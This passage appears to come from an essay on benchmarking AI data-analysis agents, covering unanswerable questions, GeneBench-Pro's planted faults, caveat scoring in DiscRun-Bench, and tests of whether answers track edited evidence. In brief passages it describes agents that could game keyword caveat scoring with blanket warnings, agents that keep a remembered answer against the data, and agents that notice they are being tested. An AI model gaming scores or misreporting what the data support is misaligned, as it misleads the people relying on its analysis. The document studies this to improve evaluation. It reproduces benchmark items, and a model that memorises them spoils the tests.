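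However, the calculation fails in other cases. It predicts 34.1% for Claude on Qwen's paraphrases, but the actual score was 28.7%. It predicts 30.5% for GPT-5.4 on Gemma's paraphrases, but GPT-5.4 scored 39.1% on these questions, on which Claude did so poorly. The calculation assumes that the model gets every changed question wrong, which is too pessimistic because a changed question can keep its old answer, for example if the filters still leave no rows or if the answer is only yes or no. Faulty paraphrases probably explain much of Claude's drop, but Claude also seems more sensitive to wording than GPT-5.4, for reasons that can't be determined from these totals.

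The open-weight models' scores hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of robustness. These models got few of the harder questions right to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall when a filter was reversed.

Because of the audit, Bentham and Srikumar sensibly don't average accuracy over the three sets of paraphrases, and they treat the results for Gemma's and Qwen's versions with caution. A benchmark builder could go further and discard faulty paraphrases before testing any models. The builder could have a different model translate each paraphrase back into filters, without seeing the template, and run them on the files. If the result differs from the answer key, the builder drops the paraphrase or has a person review it. Qwen's version of the amplitude-death question would be translated as "greater than 269.3" and fail this check. The check will also reject some good paraphrases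 that the second model misreads, but new ones are easy to generate.

### Choosing the share of unanswerable questions

A program that replied "not possible" to every question would be right on 27.8% of Bentham and Srikumar's questions, the share that is unanswerable. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B scored lower on the templates, at 26.5% and 24.2%. This strategy scores higher on benchmarks with a larger share of unanswerable questions, so overall accuracy means little unless readers know that share.

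The share of unanswerable questions also affects abstention precision, the proportion of abstentions that were right. An agent might abstain on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. Its precision would be 89% if half the questions were unanswerable, 75% at Bentham and Srikumar's share, and 47% if only a tenth were unanswerable. The agent behaves the same way in each case, so precision figures from benchmarks with different shares aren't comparable.

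For a fixed number of questions, an even split between answerable and unanswerable ones gives the most balanced test. A lower share of unanswerable questions may be closer to how people use such agents, but it leaves fewer cases for estimating how often an agent misses one. With 139 cases and a true rate of about 80%, the margin of error is nearly seven percentage points either way.

### Making the two kinds of question look alike

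An agent shouldn't be able to tell from the wording that a question has no answer. Random filters make this difficult because each extra filter removes rows. In a file of 163 rows, if each filter independently keeps a third of the rows, two filters leave about 18 rows and almost always leave at least one. Five filters leave no rows about half the time. An agent could then guess fairly well by counting the filters, without opening a file.

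Text benchmarks differ in how closely their unanswerable questions match their answerable ones. According to the dataset summary in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), KUQ uses unsolved problems and future events, which a model can often recognise as unanswerable from the question alone. MuSiQue removes one of the documents needed for an answer, and HotpotQA (as used there) replaces the supporting passages with misleading ones, so a model has to examine the evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues used pairs of school mathematics problems in which the unanswerable version was derived from the answerable one and was similar in difficulty.

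The equivalent for data files is to start with an answerable question and change one filter value until no rows remain. Both versions then have the same columns, the same number of filters and almost the same words. The new value should stay within the column's normal range, because an out-of-range value, such as a biomass limit of 900, would reveal that the question is unanswerable. The builder can then train a simple text classifier to predict answerability from the questions alone. If it does better than chance on new questions, an agent could also predict answerability without checking the data.

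### Deciding whether the prompt mentions abstention

Every prompt in InfiniteScienceGym includes an instruction to reply "not possible" if the question has no answer. This makes abstentions easy for a program to recognise, and it is fair to the agent, which might otherwise assume that it must produce a number. But it also reminds the agent that the question may be unanswerable, which a hurried user would rarely mention. Li and Gu's experiment with Qwen3 showed how much such a reminder can raise abstention.

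Developers also train models on such prompts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes generating training examples with the abstention prompt from the AA-Omniscience benchmark and keeping only fully correct answers and justified abstentions. A model trained this way may abstain better with a familiar instruction than without one.

A builder can measure the difference by running each question with and without the instruction, which doubles the number of runs. The version without it is harder to grade because an agent may express doubt, ask for the missing data or give a number with a warning, and the builder must decide in advance which of these count as abstention. If the builder can run only one version, including the instruction is better for testing whether an agent can recognise missing evidence, and omitting it is better for predicting what the agent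 will do when nobody mentions that it can abstain.

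## Building in faults that change the right answer

Each question in InfiniteScienceGym either has an answer in the files or has none. But real data often support an answer only after the analyst has noticed and corrected a fault, or only if the answer comes with a warning.

Suppose a question asks for the median glucose reading across 40 files from the fermentation experiment. If the glucose sensor read 10% low in May and a calibration file records this, the agent should correct the May readings before reporting the median. If 12 of the 40 files are missing, it should report the median for the other 28 and mention the missing files. If none of the files has a glucose column, it should not report a median.

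The remark about the 12 missing files is a caveat, a statement that an answer rests on some assumption or covers only part of the question. An agent that adds a caveat still gives an answer that a program can check, while an agent that abstains gives none. AbstentionBench counts caveats as abstentions. With data files, that rule would let an agent invent a median for an empty selection, add that the figure should be treated with caution, and get credit for abstaining.

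Scoring the caveat separately also makes more questions usable. Ferguson and colleagues left out World Bank questions for which only some of the figures were available. A benchmark builder could keep these questions by asking for the average of the countries with data and checking whether the agent names the missing ones.

### How a GeneBench-Pro problem comes about

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains 129 problems in genetics and neighbouring fields, each with faults that the agent has to find and correct. The agent gets a short description of the study, the data files and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions on method. The benchmark is a harder successor to *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), which was released in April with 103 problems. To make the new version, Li and Ho withdrew three of those problems, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29.

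All the data are synthetic. Li and Ho start from a kind of analysis that researchers do in practice and write a data-generating process, the distributions and functions from which the program draws the data. They build 3 to 13 decision points into each problem, with a median of 6. At each one, a plausible wrong choice leads to a different final answer.

They favor simulation because real datasets usually allow several reasonable analyses, and the risk of marking a sound one wrong grows with each step. If a sound analyst has a 10% chance at each of six steps of making a defensible choice that the answer key doesn't allow, only 53% of sound analyses will pass, and the benchmark will look harder than it is. With simulated data, the builder can add evidence that rules out all but one analysis, and can make faults so large that any reasonable cutoff catches them.

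The faults resemble laboratory accidents. OpenAI's *Innerhalb von Genebench-Pro* (2026), the German version of its page on ten public problems, includes one in which the ancestry labels on one chromosome are swapped. In another, stray RNA contaminates both the gene of interest and the markers that identify the cells to study, so the agent has to remove the contamination before choosing the cells.

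The prompts also state that the data came from a real experiment and that the agent's reasoning will count towards the grade. Both statements are false, since the data are simulated and the reasoning field does not affect the grade. One public prompt describes its gene names as synthetic labels and then states that the experiment was real. An agent that notices the contradiction may conclude that it is being tested.

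### A cholesterol study with three faults

Li and Ho, for example, document one problem from the April version in detail, including its equations. In this problem, a study looks for a genetic variant that raises LDL cholesterol. The study invited 520 people and recorded how many copies (0, 1 or 2) each person carries of each of 60 variants. In the simulation, only variant 42 affects LDL cholesterol, and each copy adds 10.8 mg/dL. The agent must name the variant with the strongest association, estimate its effect per copy, and estimate the mean LDL cholesterol of everyone invited. All three answers must refer to people's levels without treatment.

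Many participants take statins, which lower the laboratory readings. The simulator subtracts 16 + 24R mg/dL, with some noise, from a statin user's reading, where R runs from 0 to 1 and measures how regularly the person refills prescriptions. A file gives the earlier, untreated levels of 100 participants. The average gap between the untreated level and the laboratory reading is close to zero among those with the lowest refill scores and 37 mg/dL among those with the highest. The agent should fit a regression on these 100 people to predict the untreated level, then apply it to everyone with a laboratory reading.

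Only 235 people came to the laboratory, and those with high finger-prick cholesterol were overrepresented. Attendance was 15% in the fifth of invitees with the lowest readings and 76% in the highest fifth. The agent can correct for this by weighting each attendee by the overall attendance rate, 45%, divided by that person's predicted chance of attending. This gives a weight of 3 to someone with a 15% chance and 0.6 to someone with a 76% chance.

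The last fault is in the genetic data. Variants 18 and 19 are damaged copies of variant 42, with errors that depend on cholesterol. Variant 18 has readings for only 85% of attendees, below the usual requirement of 95%. Variant 19 has no gaps, but some people with one copy are recorded as having two. A Hardy–Weinberg test can reveal this by comparing the numbers of people with 0, 1 and 2 copies with those expected under random mating. An agent that skips both this test and the check for missing readings reports variant 18, with an effect of 13.23. An agent that skips only the Hardy–Weinberg test reports variant 19.

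To check that mistakes change the answer enough, Li and Ho ran ablations, repeating the analysis with a step left out or replaced by a plausible shortcut. All the analyses in the table lead to the correct variant, 42.

| Analysis | Effect per copy (mg/dL) | Mean cholesterol (mg/dL) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three corrections | 9.96 | 123.09 | pass |
| Same, with fewer predictors in the statin correction | 10.20 | 123.69 | pass |
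| Same, but statin correction ignores refills | 9.28 | 122.84 | fail |
| Statin correction, no weighting | 8.28 | 129.65 | fail |
| Add 30 for people who report taking statins, no weighting | 4.77 | 123.12 | fail |
| Laboratory readings as recorded, no weighting | 4.56 | 110.48 | fail |
| All three corrections, but no age, sex or other covariates in the final regression | 10.63 | 123.09 | fail |

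A program grades the answer. To pass, the agent must name variant 42, give an effect within 0.40 of 9.96, and give a mean within 1.00 of 123.09. The analysis that adds a flat 30 shows why it helps to grade several quantities. The errors from its crude statin correction and unrepresentative sample nearly cancel out in the mean, which is almost perfect, but its effect is less than half the correct value.

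### What the tolerance decides

The answer key uses 9.96, the result of the intended analysis on this sample, rather than the simulator's value of 10.8. This is sensible because an agent should be graded on what it can learn from the files, and no agent could recover the simulator's exact value from them. But the p-value for variant 42 implies a standard error of about 1.1 mg/dL, roughly three times the tolerance. The grader is therefore checking whether the agent did nearly the same calculation as the key, which is fair only if the prompt and data determine that calculation.

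Here they mostly do, but I would not say entirely.

 

The prompt doesn't mention covariates, and in the simulation variant 42 is unrelated to age, sex or body mass, so leaving them out of the final regression should add noise but no bias. Doing so gives an estimate of 10.63, which is marked wrong even though it happens to be closer to the simulated effect than the official answer is. The official answer is reasonable, since most geneticists would include the covariates, but omitting them isn't a blunder like ignoring the statins.

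Variant 19 also fails the Hardy–Weinberg test only narrowly. The official analysis rejects variants with a p-value below one in a million, and variant 19's is about one in two million. An analyst using a cutoff of one in ten million would keep it and name the wrong variant. That conflicts with Li and Ho's rule that nearby reasonable cutoffs should lead to the same grade.

Outside review caught larger problems. For the newer benchmark, Li and Ho sent 84 candidate problems to 11 specialists and withdrew two problems. One reviewer found that an answer key did not implement its intended standard method. Another found a faulty formula in a simulator, and a third pointed out a defensible treatment of uncertainty that the grader would have rejected. Li and Ho corrected these faults, but 47 of the 129 problems had no outside review. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34% of its attempts on the unreviewed problems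 and 26% on the reviewed ones, so there is no sign that bad answer keys are lowering scores, although the two groups may differ in difficulty.

### Noticing a fault without acting on it

The table gives pass rates at each model's best setting, averaged over the 129 problems.

| Model | Pass rate (%) | 95% interval | Problems never solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9 | 2.7–7.4 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1 | 5.1–11.6 | 70.5 |
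| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 8.2–16.1 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0 | 11.0–21.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7 | 22.5–35.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5 | 24.3–38.9 | 55.8 |

Claude and Sol Pro had five attempts at each problem and the others had ten, which makes those two look worse in the last column. The difference between Sol and Sol Pro is well within the margin of error. Scores also depend on the set of problems. GPT-5.5 reached 25.0% on the April benchmark, and Sol reached only 16.3% on a set of 50 problems, weighted towards harder tasks, that OpenAI gave to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

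These figures date from June 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) predicted that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the 31.5% reported at launch is a poor guide to how well models can do now.

OpenAI tested its own models on its own benchmark, and used GPT models to find and harden weak problems during development. OpenAI suspected that this would put GPT models at a disadvantage, since it removes problems they find easy. But it could also help them, because developers who study GPT runs are more likely to discover, and allow for, the valid methods that GPT models prefer.

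Li and Ho describe the typical failure as a gap between noticing a fault and acting on it. In one problem, the model has to calculate a protein's level from six fragments, two of which respond to the gene differently from the other four. GPT-5.5 corrected some measurement errors and then averaged all six. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the fragments, dropped those two and averaged the rest.

In a clearer example from the April benchmark, GPT-5.4 was estimating how a gene affects a pattern of mutations in tumours. It suspected that tight clusters of mutations, which were the fault it was supposed to remove, were distorting the result. It removed them and saw the estimate change, but put them back because it decided that the question was about the total.

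These comparisons are persuasive as examples, but Li and Ho chose them by hand from the models' own accounts of their work and don't count how often each kind of failure occurs. OpenAI quotes a slightly different impression from one of their reviewers, Lex Flagel of the company Gencove, who said that agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues". This could also mean that they don't look hard enough for them.

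An agent that usually makes the right decision can still fail most problems that require many decisions. If a problem has six independent decision points and the agent gets each right 81% of the time, it will pass only 28% of the time. On the April benchmark, problems with more decision points did have lower pass rates, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.22).

A pass rate doesn't show which step an agent got wrong, and it gives no credit for reporting a fault the agent couldn't correct. An agent that notices the effect of statins, fails to correct for it and says so scores zero, the same as an agent that never opened the file on untreated levels.

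### Traps in real datasets

DiscRun-Bench rewards that kind of honesty. Chen and Arifuzzaman (*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*) built it from real datasets, such as river flows, Chicago food inspections and the historical membership of the S&P 500 share index, and catalogued the traps in each one. The index data, for example, can lead to survivorship bias, in which an analyst studies only the companies that lasted and overestimates past returns.

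The benchmark has ten families of tasks, with 33 variants in total. All variants in a family use the same data and contain the same traps. One variant per family gives no hint, so the agent has to find the traps itself. The other 23 mostly draw attention to a particular trap or give instructions for handling problems, such as skipping a bad file and reporting it. Comparing results with and without this help shows whether an agent fails to find a trap or fails to handle one it knows about.

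Chen and Arifuzzaman also vary how much the agent knows about the data. At the lowest level it gets the raw files and a generic request to clean and prepare them. At the middle level it gets the same files with a specific task, and at the highest level it also gets the documentation, such as format descriptions and lists of codes. They did not run every variant at every level.

Each run gets one score for correct data and another for the share of relevant traps that the agent mentions. A run passes if the data are correct and the required caveats are present, and counts as partial if only one of these is true. An agent that produces the right table without mentioning any traps and one that produces a wrong table but mentions them all both count as partial, but their separate scores differ.

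When given a specific task and a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70% of the variants, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 57%, GPT-4o-mini 9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite none. All four are well behind current models. Documentation did not always help. On a task that combined World Bank figures with another source, Sonnet passed without the documentation but ran out of steps with it, though each condition was run only once.

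Averages also hide large differences between traps. Sonnet and Haiku together mentioned a unit conversion in 37 of 38 cases. But when a dataset's documentation described a format that didn't match the file, they mentioned the mismatch in only one of 37. A benchmark with more unit conversions would make both models look much more careful.

### Unable to warn, or never asked to?

An agent may leave out a caveat because it didn't spot the trap, or because nothing in its instructions made it think about traps. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this by putting Haiku 4.5 through a procedure with four stages:

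1. **Plan:** the model reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. **Run:** the usual agent does the work with this plan in its prompt, and may override the plan if the data contradict it.
3. **Verify:** the model reviews the submitted answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
4. **Resolve:** if the check fails, the agent tries again with corrections, or the procedure refers the task to a person.

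The procedure does not list the traps in each dataset. Across 38 combinations of variant and documentation level, each run three times, it raised the share of caveats that Haiku gave from 0.74 to 0.90. Sonnet, a larger model, scored 0.85 without the procedure. In variants without hints, Haiku's rate rose from 0.57 to 0.74, close to its rate with hints but no planning (0.76).

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that whether a model reports data problems depends largely on what the procedure asks for. The model and tools stayed the same, so the result shows that Haiku was able to give many of the caveats it had left out. This fits Li and Gu's finding that two sentences about abstaining made Qwen3 abstain far more often.

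But a lack of prompting can't be the whole explanation. Without the procedure, Haiku still missed about a quarter of the caveats the hints pointed to. The procedure also failed to help two models that lacked the ability to benefit from it. GPT-4o-mini filled up its context window, and Flash-Lite couldn't make good use of the plan.

A more awkward problem with the comparison is that the new procedure came with a more tolerant parser. In 22 of 147 runs without the procedure, Haiku wrapped its answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the grader rejected it as invalid. The new parser accepts such answers. The overall task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 0.10 of the gain to planning, 0.09 to the parser and only 0.01 to the retries, with 0.02 lost on tasks that got worse.

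The saved outputs didn't allow the same correction for the caveat rate. If the grader found no caveats in the 15% of runs with the extra layer, the remaining runs must have averaged about 0.87. In that case, a better parser alone could account for most of the rise to 0.90. This is a worst case, and the effect of planning on the task score suggests that the parser accounted for less of the rise than that. Still, measuring how much planning contributed would require rerunning the experiment with the same parser in both versions.

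### Counting caveats by keyword

DiscRun-Bench detects caveats by searching the agent's written answer for patterns of words. This takes little compute, gives the same result every time and doesn't require another language model to judge the answer. However, a pattern can miss a good caveat that is worded unexpectedly. For example, an agent might write that the data leave out companies that went bankrupt, and get no credit because the pattern only matches "survivorship".

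It can also accept an empty caveat. On the food inspection task, GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation, but its code didn't follow the policy those terms described. The separate check on the data stops such an agent from passing outright, though the agent may still get credit for the caveat. The risk is greatest at the highest documentation level, where the documentation supplies the right terms. A higher caveat rate there may therefore partly reflect copying.

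The planning procedure could inflate the count in a similar way, because it makes the agent list topics to cover, and a longer answer has more chances to match a pattern. Chen and Arifuzzaman checked part of this by excluding task families whose vocabulary overlapped with the procedure's prompts, and the gain stayed between 0.125 and 0.165. They list the reliance on keywords as a limitation and report no comparison of the pattern matches with human readers' judgments.

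Both caveat rates measure only the share of real traps that an agent mentions. Neither counts false warnings, so an agent could raise its score by ending every answer with a paragraph about missing data, units, survivorship and conflicting sources, which users would soon stop reading.

A builder can make this strategy fail by including copies of the data without the trap and counting any warning about the trap in those copies as an error. Asking for details that the agent can only get from the files also helps. In the fermentation example, the agent would have to say that 12 of the 40 files are missing and list their run numbers, and a program could compare that list with the correct one.

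## Removing or reversing the evidence behind an answer

Comparing an agent's responses to different copies of the data can also show whether its answer depended on the evidence. Zhang and Li run the same agent on the original files and on copies with the evidence removed or reversed, much as Liu and colleagues pair their tasks. An agent that works from the data should respond differently to each version, while one that remembers the answer will tend to repeat it.

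### Four versions of one question's data

One BAISBench question is which gene marker identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The official answer is PECAM1, a well-known endothelial marker. The data file comes from a published study of the tendon and records how active each gene is in each cell.

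Zhang and Li determine which option the data support by calculating a reference statistic that they register in advance. In this case, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the option with the largest value counts as the supported one. They then make three edited versions of the file.

| Version | Edit | Option that the data support |
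|---|---|---|
| Original | none | PECAM1 |
| Null | reorder the cells and genes, rename the cells and donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawal | delete PECAM1 | none, because PECAM1 has no value |
| Flip | swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

The null version reorders the rows as a control. If reordering changed an agent's answers, a changed answer after a real edit would be little evidence that the edit caused it. Across all the questions, the Claude agents' answers on the null version matched those on the original 98% of the time, the same rate at which two runs on the original agreed.

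The edits depend on the question. For a question about the most common cell type, the withdrawal version has equal numbers of the competing types, and the flip version has fewer cells of the originally most common type, so another type outnumbers them. For a comparison of patients with healthy people, the withdrawal version leaves out one group.

The method works only for questions that a single calculation can settle, and most BAISBench questions aren't like that. Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, had GPT-4o turn findings from 41 published studies into questions, allowing findings that combine the data with outside knowledge. One question is about the role of a type of fibroblast in intestinal development, which no single calculation can determine. So only 22 of the 193 questions qualified, and Zhang and Li dropped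 the four whose official answers were unsupported, leaving 18. In one of those four, the gene OLIG1 marked the cells in question more strongly than the official answer, BCAN.

### Checking the edits and closing leaks

A single-cell file usually holds the same measurements in several forms, such as raw counts and normalised values. If a benchmark builder deletes the gene PECAM1 from only one copy, an agent can still find it in another. Zhang and Li apply each gene edit to every copy, then recompute the reference statistic on every edited file and separately on the raw counts.

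The files may include per-gene statistics or other results that the original researchers computed from the unedited data, and these can also reveal an edit. The program that writes the edited versions therefore leaves such results out. It also writes the original version, because an agent might otherwise respond to the difference in format.

A less obvious leak can come from the header of a gzip-compressed table, which can store the file's name and a timestamp. If a builder swaps two files by renaming them, each header still contains the old name. The program prevents this by writing each file's current name and a timestamp of zero in the header.

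An agent might also look for the other versions on the same computer. Each run starts in a new folder with a random name and has no web access. Zhang and Li audited all 16,091 tool calls in 2,944 runs and found no attempt to open another version or an answer key.

These checks confirm what one statistic shows, but another sound analysis may still support the old answer. Two of the questions have this problem. In one, an analyst can reasonably count "progenitor" cells in the gut as enterocytes, the cells that absorb nutrients, which changes the most common cell type. Excluding both questions raises the share of Claude runs that follow the flip from 61% to 65%, so the two questions don't explain the main result.

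### Sixteen runs on the tendon question

Each model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompt, tools and limits. There were 16 runs on each version of the file. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 ran three times each in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra ran three times each in Codex CLI, and Sonnet 5 also ran once in Biomni, a harness for biomedical research. At the end of a run, the model gives an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a judgement of whether the data support the answer fully, partially or not at all. It can also say it can't tell whether they do.

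All 16 runs chose PECAM1 on the original file and again on the null version. The other two versions separated them.

| Runs | Withdrawal version | Flip version | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 of Haiku | PECAM1, but data cannot decide | PAX7 | derived |
| 2 of Terra | PECAM1, partial support | PAX7 | eliminated |
| The other 11 | PECAM1, partial support | PECAM1 | recalled |

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) combines the results from the three informative versions:

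EGA = (1/n) × Σ (C × W × F)

The sum covers n runs, and each factor is 1 or 0. C is 1 if the agent is correct on the original data. W is 1 if, in the matching run on the withdrawal version, the agent either changes its answer or reports that the data are insufficient to determine the answer. F is 1 if its answer in the matching run on the flip version is the one the edited data support. A stricter variant sets W to 1 only if the agent reports the missing evidence.

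For the tendon question, C equals 1 in all 16 runs, W in three and F in five. All three values equal 1 only in the three Haiku runs, so the EGA is 3/16, or 19%. The strict variant is also 19% because Haiku reported the gap in each of those runs. Haiku still chose PECAM1 because the question did not allow abstaining.

The routes in the table describe how the agent responded to the edits, which may not match how it reasoned. On the withdrawal version, Opus noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it as "the only option left". Opus reached this answer by elimination, but the run counts as recalled because Opus also kept PECAM1 after the flip.

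Elimination can also be sound reasoning from the data. With PECAM1 deleted, the file still shows whether the other three genes are active in endothelial cells. If none of them fits and one of the four options must be right, the answer is PECAM1. An agent that reasons this way has used the remaining evidence, but EGA gives it no credit unless it also reports the missing data. About a fifth of correct runs across all the questions follow this pattern, so EGA probably understates how many answers depended on the data.

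### Could one run be enough?

Every agent gave the same correct answer on the original tendon file, so scoring that answer can't distinguish Haiku from Opus. Zhang and Li argue that no single run can show that an answer is grounded in evidence, because grounding depends on what the agent would have answered if the data had been different.

Reading the trajectory, the full record of a run with each tool call and its result, is not enough to tell whether the analysis determined the answer. Opus's trajectory on the original file looks like a careful analyst's, but Opus gave the same answer after the flip, so its analysis had not determined the answer.

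A single run can disprove grounding if the tool log shows that the agent never opened a file, because the file's contents can't have influenced its answer. Such answers can still score well. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld the files from agents on three data-analysis benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 87% on DAEval, but by only 44% on DiscoveryBench and 41% on QRData. A builder should check for runs in which the agent opened no files before creating any edited versions, though passing this check proves little because an agent can open a file and ignore it.

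Nie and colleagues remove a question if at least three of five models answer it correctly without the files. This filter improves a test of data analysis, but it would probably remove most of the questions discussed here, since the Claude models usually answered 15 of the 18 without data. The remaining questions would involve little prior knowledge that could conflict with the data, so they couldn't test whether an agent sets such knowledge aside.

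How much one run can show also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. If an agent reports the right median glucose to four digits for an invented fermentation, it is very unlikely to have guessed, so even one run is strong evidence, though not logical proof, that the answer is grounded in the data. On the single-cell questions, the Claude agents' accuracy was 95% with the data and 83% without. A correct answer there is only 1.14 times as likely when the agent has the data, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the agent used them.

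A single run can also mislead because answers vary by chance between runs. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex yes-or-no research questions about 11 real datasets. They ran it 100 times on each dataset and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled. For every dataset, at least one run favoured "yes". For six of them, the full set of runs did not support a "yes", either because the average answer wasn't "yes" or because the agent's answers on real and shuffled data overlapped too much.

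Some questions may need only one run of the agent. A builder could require the agent to submit a program that computes its answer from the files, then run that program on the withdrawal and flip versions. This test would miss choices the agent made after looking at the original data and then wrote into the program, so it can't fully replace rerunning the agent.

### Accuracy and grounding across 18 questions

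The table gives percentages for the 18 single-cell questions. The two middle columns show how often an agent reported that the withdrawal version could not support an answer and how often it reversed its answer on the flip version.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reported withdrawal | Followed flip | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
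| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5 in Biomni | 100 | not run | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The 41% EGA in the opening section is the average for the three Claude models in Claude Code. With the evidence withdrawn, they still earned 77% of the official credit. In 35% of those runs, they reported that the answer couldn't be determined from the data, but in 84% of the runs with such a report they gave the official answer anyway.

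The agents reacted to the missing evidence in other ways. Their mean confidence fell from 90 to 69, and they still claimed full support from the data in only 16% of runs. The median run took 49 seconds instead of 30, and the extra work usually confirmed that the gene or group was missing. The multiple-choice format then led the agents to give a definite answer despite their doubt.

The flip results are harder to attribute to the format, because the edited data do support one of the options. The Claude agents switched to that option in 61% of flips and kept the original answer in 30% of runs.

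Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, but this is little evidence that weaker models rely more on the data. With only six agents, the negative relationship between accuracy and EGA isn't statistically significant. Part of Haiku's lead also comes from cases where it changed its answer after withdrawal but didn't report a gap. Naming a wrong gene instead of the remembered one doesn't help a researcher whose file lacks the deciding gene. The strict variant, on which every agent scores between 17% and 28%, is more useful for someone who needs to know when data are missing.

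Zhang and Li also edited four of GeneBench-Pro's synthetic problems, which are hard to answer from memory. Each edit changes the correct answer in an exactly known way. In one problem, about loops in folded DNA, swapping the patient and control files changes the correct difference from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus estimated 1.87 on the original and −1.87 on the edited version. Its estimate changed sign correctly but fell outside the grader's tolerance both times, so it scored zero on both versions. An agent that ignored the swap and answered 1.87 both times would have received the same scores.

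The Claude agents' answers changed as they should in 53% of cases across the four problems. Two runs on identical data agreed in only 47% of cases, so the inconsistent answers may reflect unstable analysis more than a failure to respond to changes in the data. The withdrawal versions are harder to interpret. When Zhang and Li shuffled genotypes between donors, agents estimated an effect close to zero and never reported that the signal was gone. But "no detectable effect" is a valid result for shuffled data, so this is weaker evidence of a failure than choosing a deleted gene.

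### Hiding the gene names

An agent may keep its answer after a flip because it can't do the analysis or because it relies on what it already knows. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their files with a code such as G21386. They also removed the database identifiers that would let an agent look up the names. The reference statistic still gave the same option in every version. The table gives percentages for the three Claude models.

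| Measure | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Followed flip | 58 | 93 |
| Reported withdrawal | 34 | 44 |
| Official credit after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |
| EGA | 39 | 69 |

Accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options when the agents had no data, but it barely changed when they had data, so they could do the analysis. They also followed nearly every flip once they could no longer recognise the genes. The GPT models changed in the same way.

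One question remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its background text and remembered its finding about genes linked to macular degeneration. Excluding this question makes the change slightly larger, with the share of flips followed rising from 54% to 93%. Results for withdrawal improved less because agents could still answer by elimination with codes. They checked the three genes they could find, saw that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

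This is good evidence that knowledge about the genes stops agents from following the flips, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to use that knowledge. With real names, an agent can see that PECAM1 and PAX7 have exchanged their usual patterns and suspect a mistake in the file. Replacing the names with codes removes both the remembered answer and this reason for suspicion, so the experiment can't show whether agents ignored the data in favor of the remembered answer or had reasonable doubts about the file.

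### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A scientist who finds PAX7 throughout the blood vessels and no PECAM1 would probably suspect swapped labels before doubting the established markers. The original answer also fits the question's wording better, since editing a file doesn't change which marker the researchers used.

A formula in Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, shows when evidence should overcome a familiar belief:

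log(posterior odds) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(prior odds)

The likelihood ratio compares how well the unfamiliar and familiar explanations predict the data, while the prior odds compare how plausible an analyst found them before seeing the data. Suppose the analyst thinks that one file in 1,000 has swapped gene labels and that the chance of tendon vessels really using PAX7 instead of PECAM1 is one in a million. If both explanations predict the same table, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The odds remain 1,000 to 1 in favour of a labelling error, and measuring more cells of the same kind won't change them.

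Zhang and Li's best argument in reply is that in most runs that keep the original answer, the agent never mentions a conflict. An analyst who rejects a measurement should say so, and a reader can't check a doubt that the agent doesn't express. The agents did give some sign of doubt, since they claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs that kept the answer. But a reader who sees "partial support" wouldn't know that the file contradicts the answer.

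They also argue that agents resist flips that look biologically ordinary. On the seven questions about cell-type numbers or proportions, where a change should arouse little suspicion, the Claude agents followed 67% of flips, barely more than the overall 61%. However, the results for individual questions make this argument less convincing. Two of the seven questions allow a second defensible analysis, and the agents followed the flip two thirds of the time on one of these and never on the other. On the remaining five, they always followed the flip on four and never on one. With so few questions, it remains possible that agents follow plausible flips quite reliably.

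In some runs, models openly rejected the data. One flip moved the activity of RHO, a gene for a light-sensitive protein, from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Sonnet measured activity of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, but it wrote that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and chose rods based on known biology. Zhang and Li object that agents apply such doubt only to evidence against the expected answer. That is a fair concern about agents in general, but a good colleague would write the explanation Sonnet gave here.

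The same problem affects a test in *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that swaps two labels that distinguish single cells from clumps of tumour and immune cells. Many models changed their result back to fit the expected biology. Diks and colleagues class this as prior knowledge masking the evidence. They don't report in how many runs this happened, or how often the model did it because it had found signs of the swap in the other measurements.

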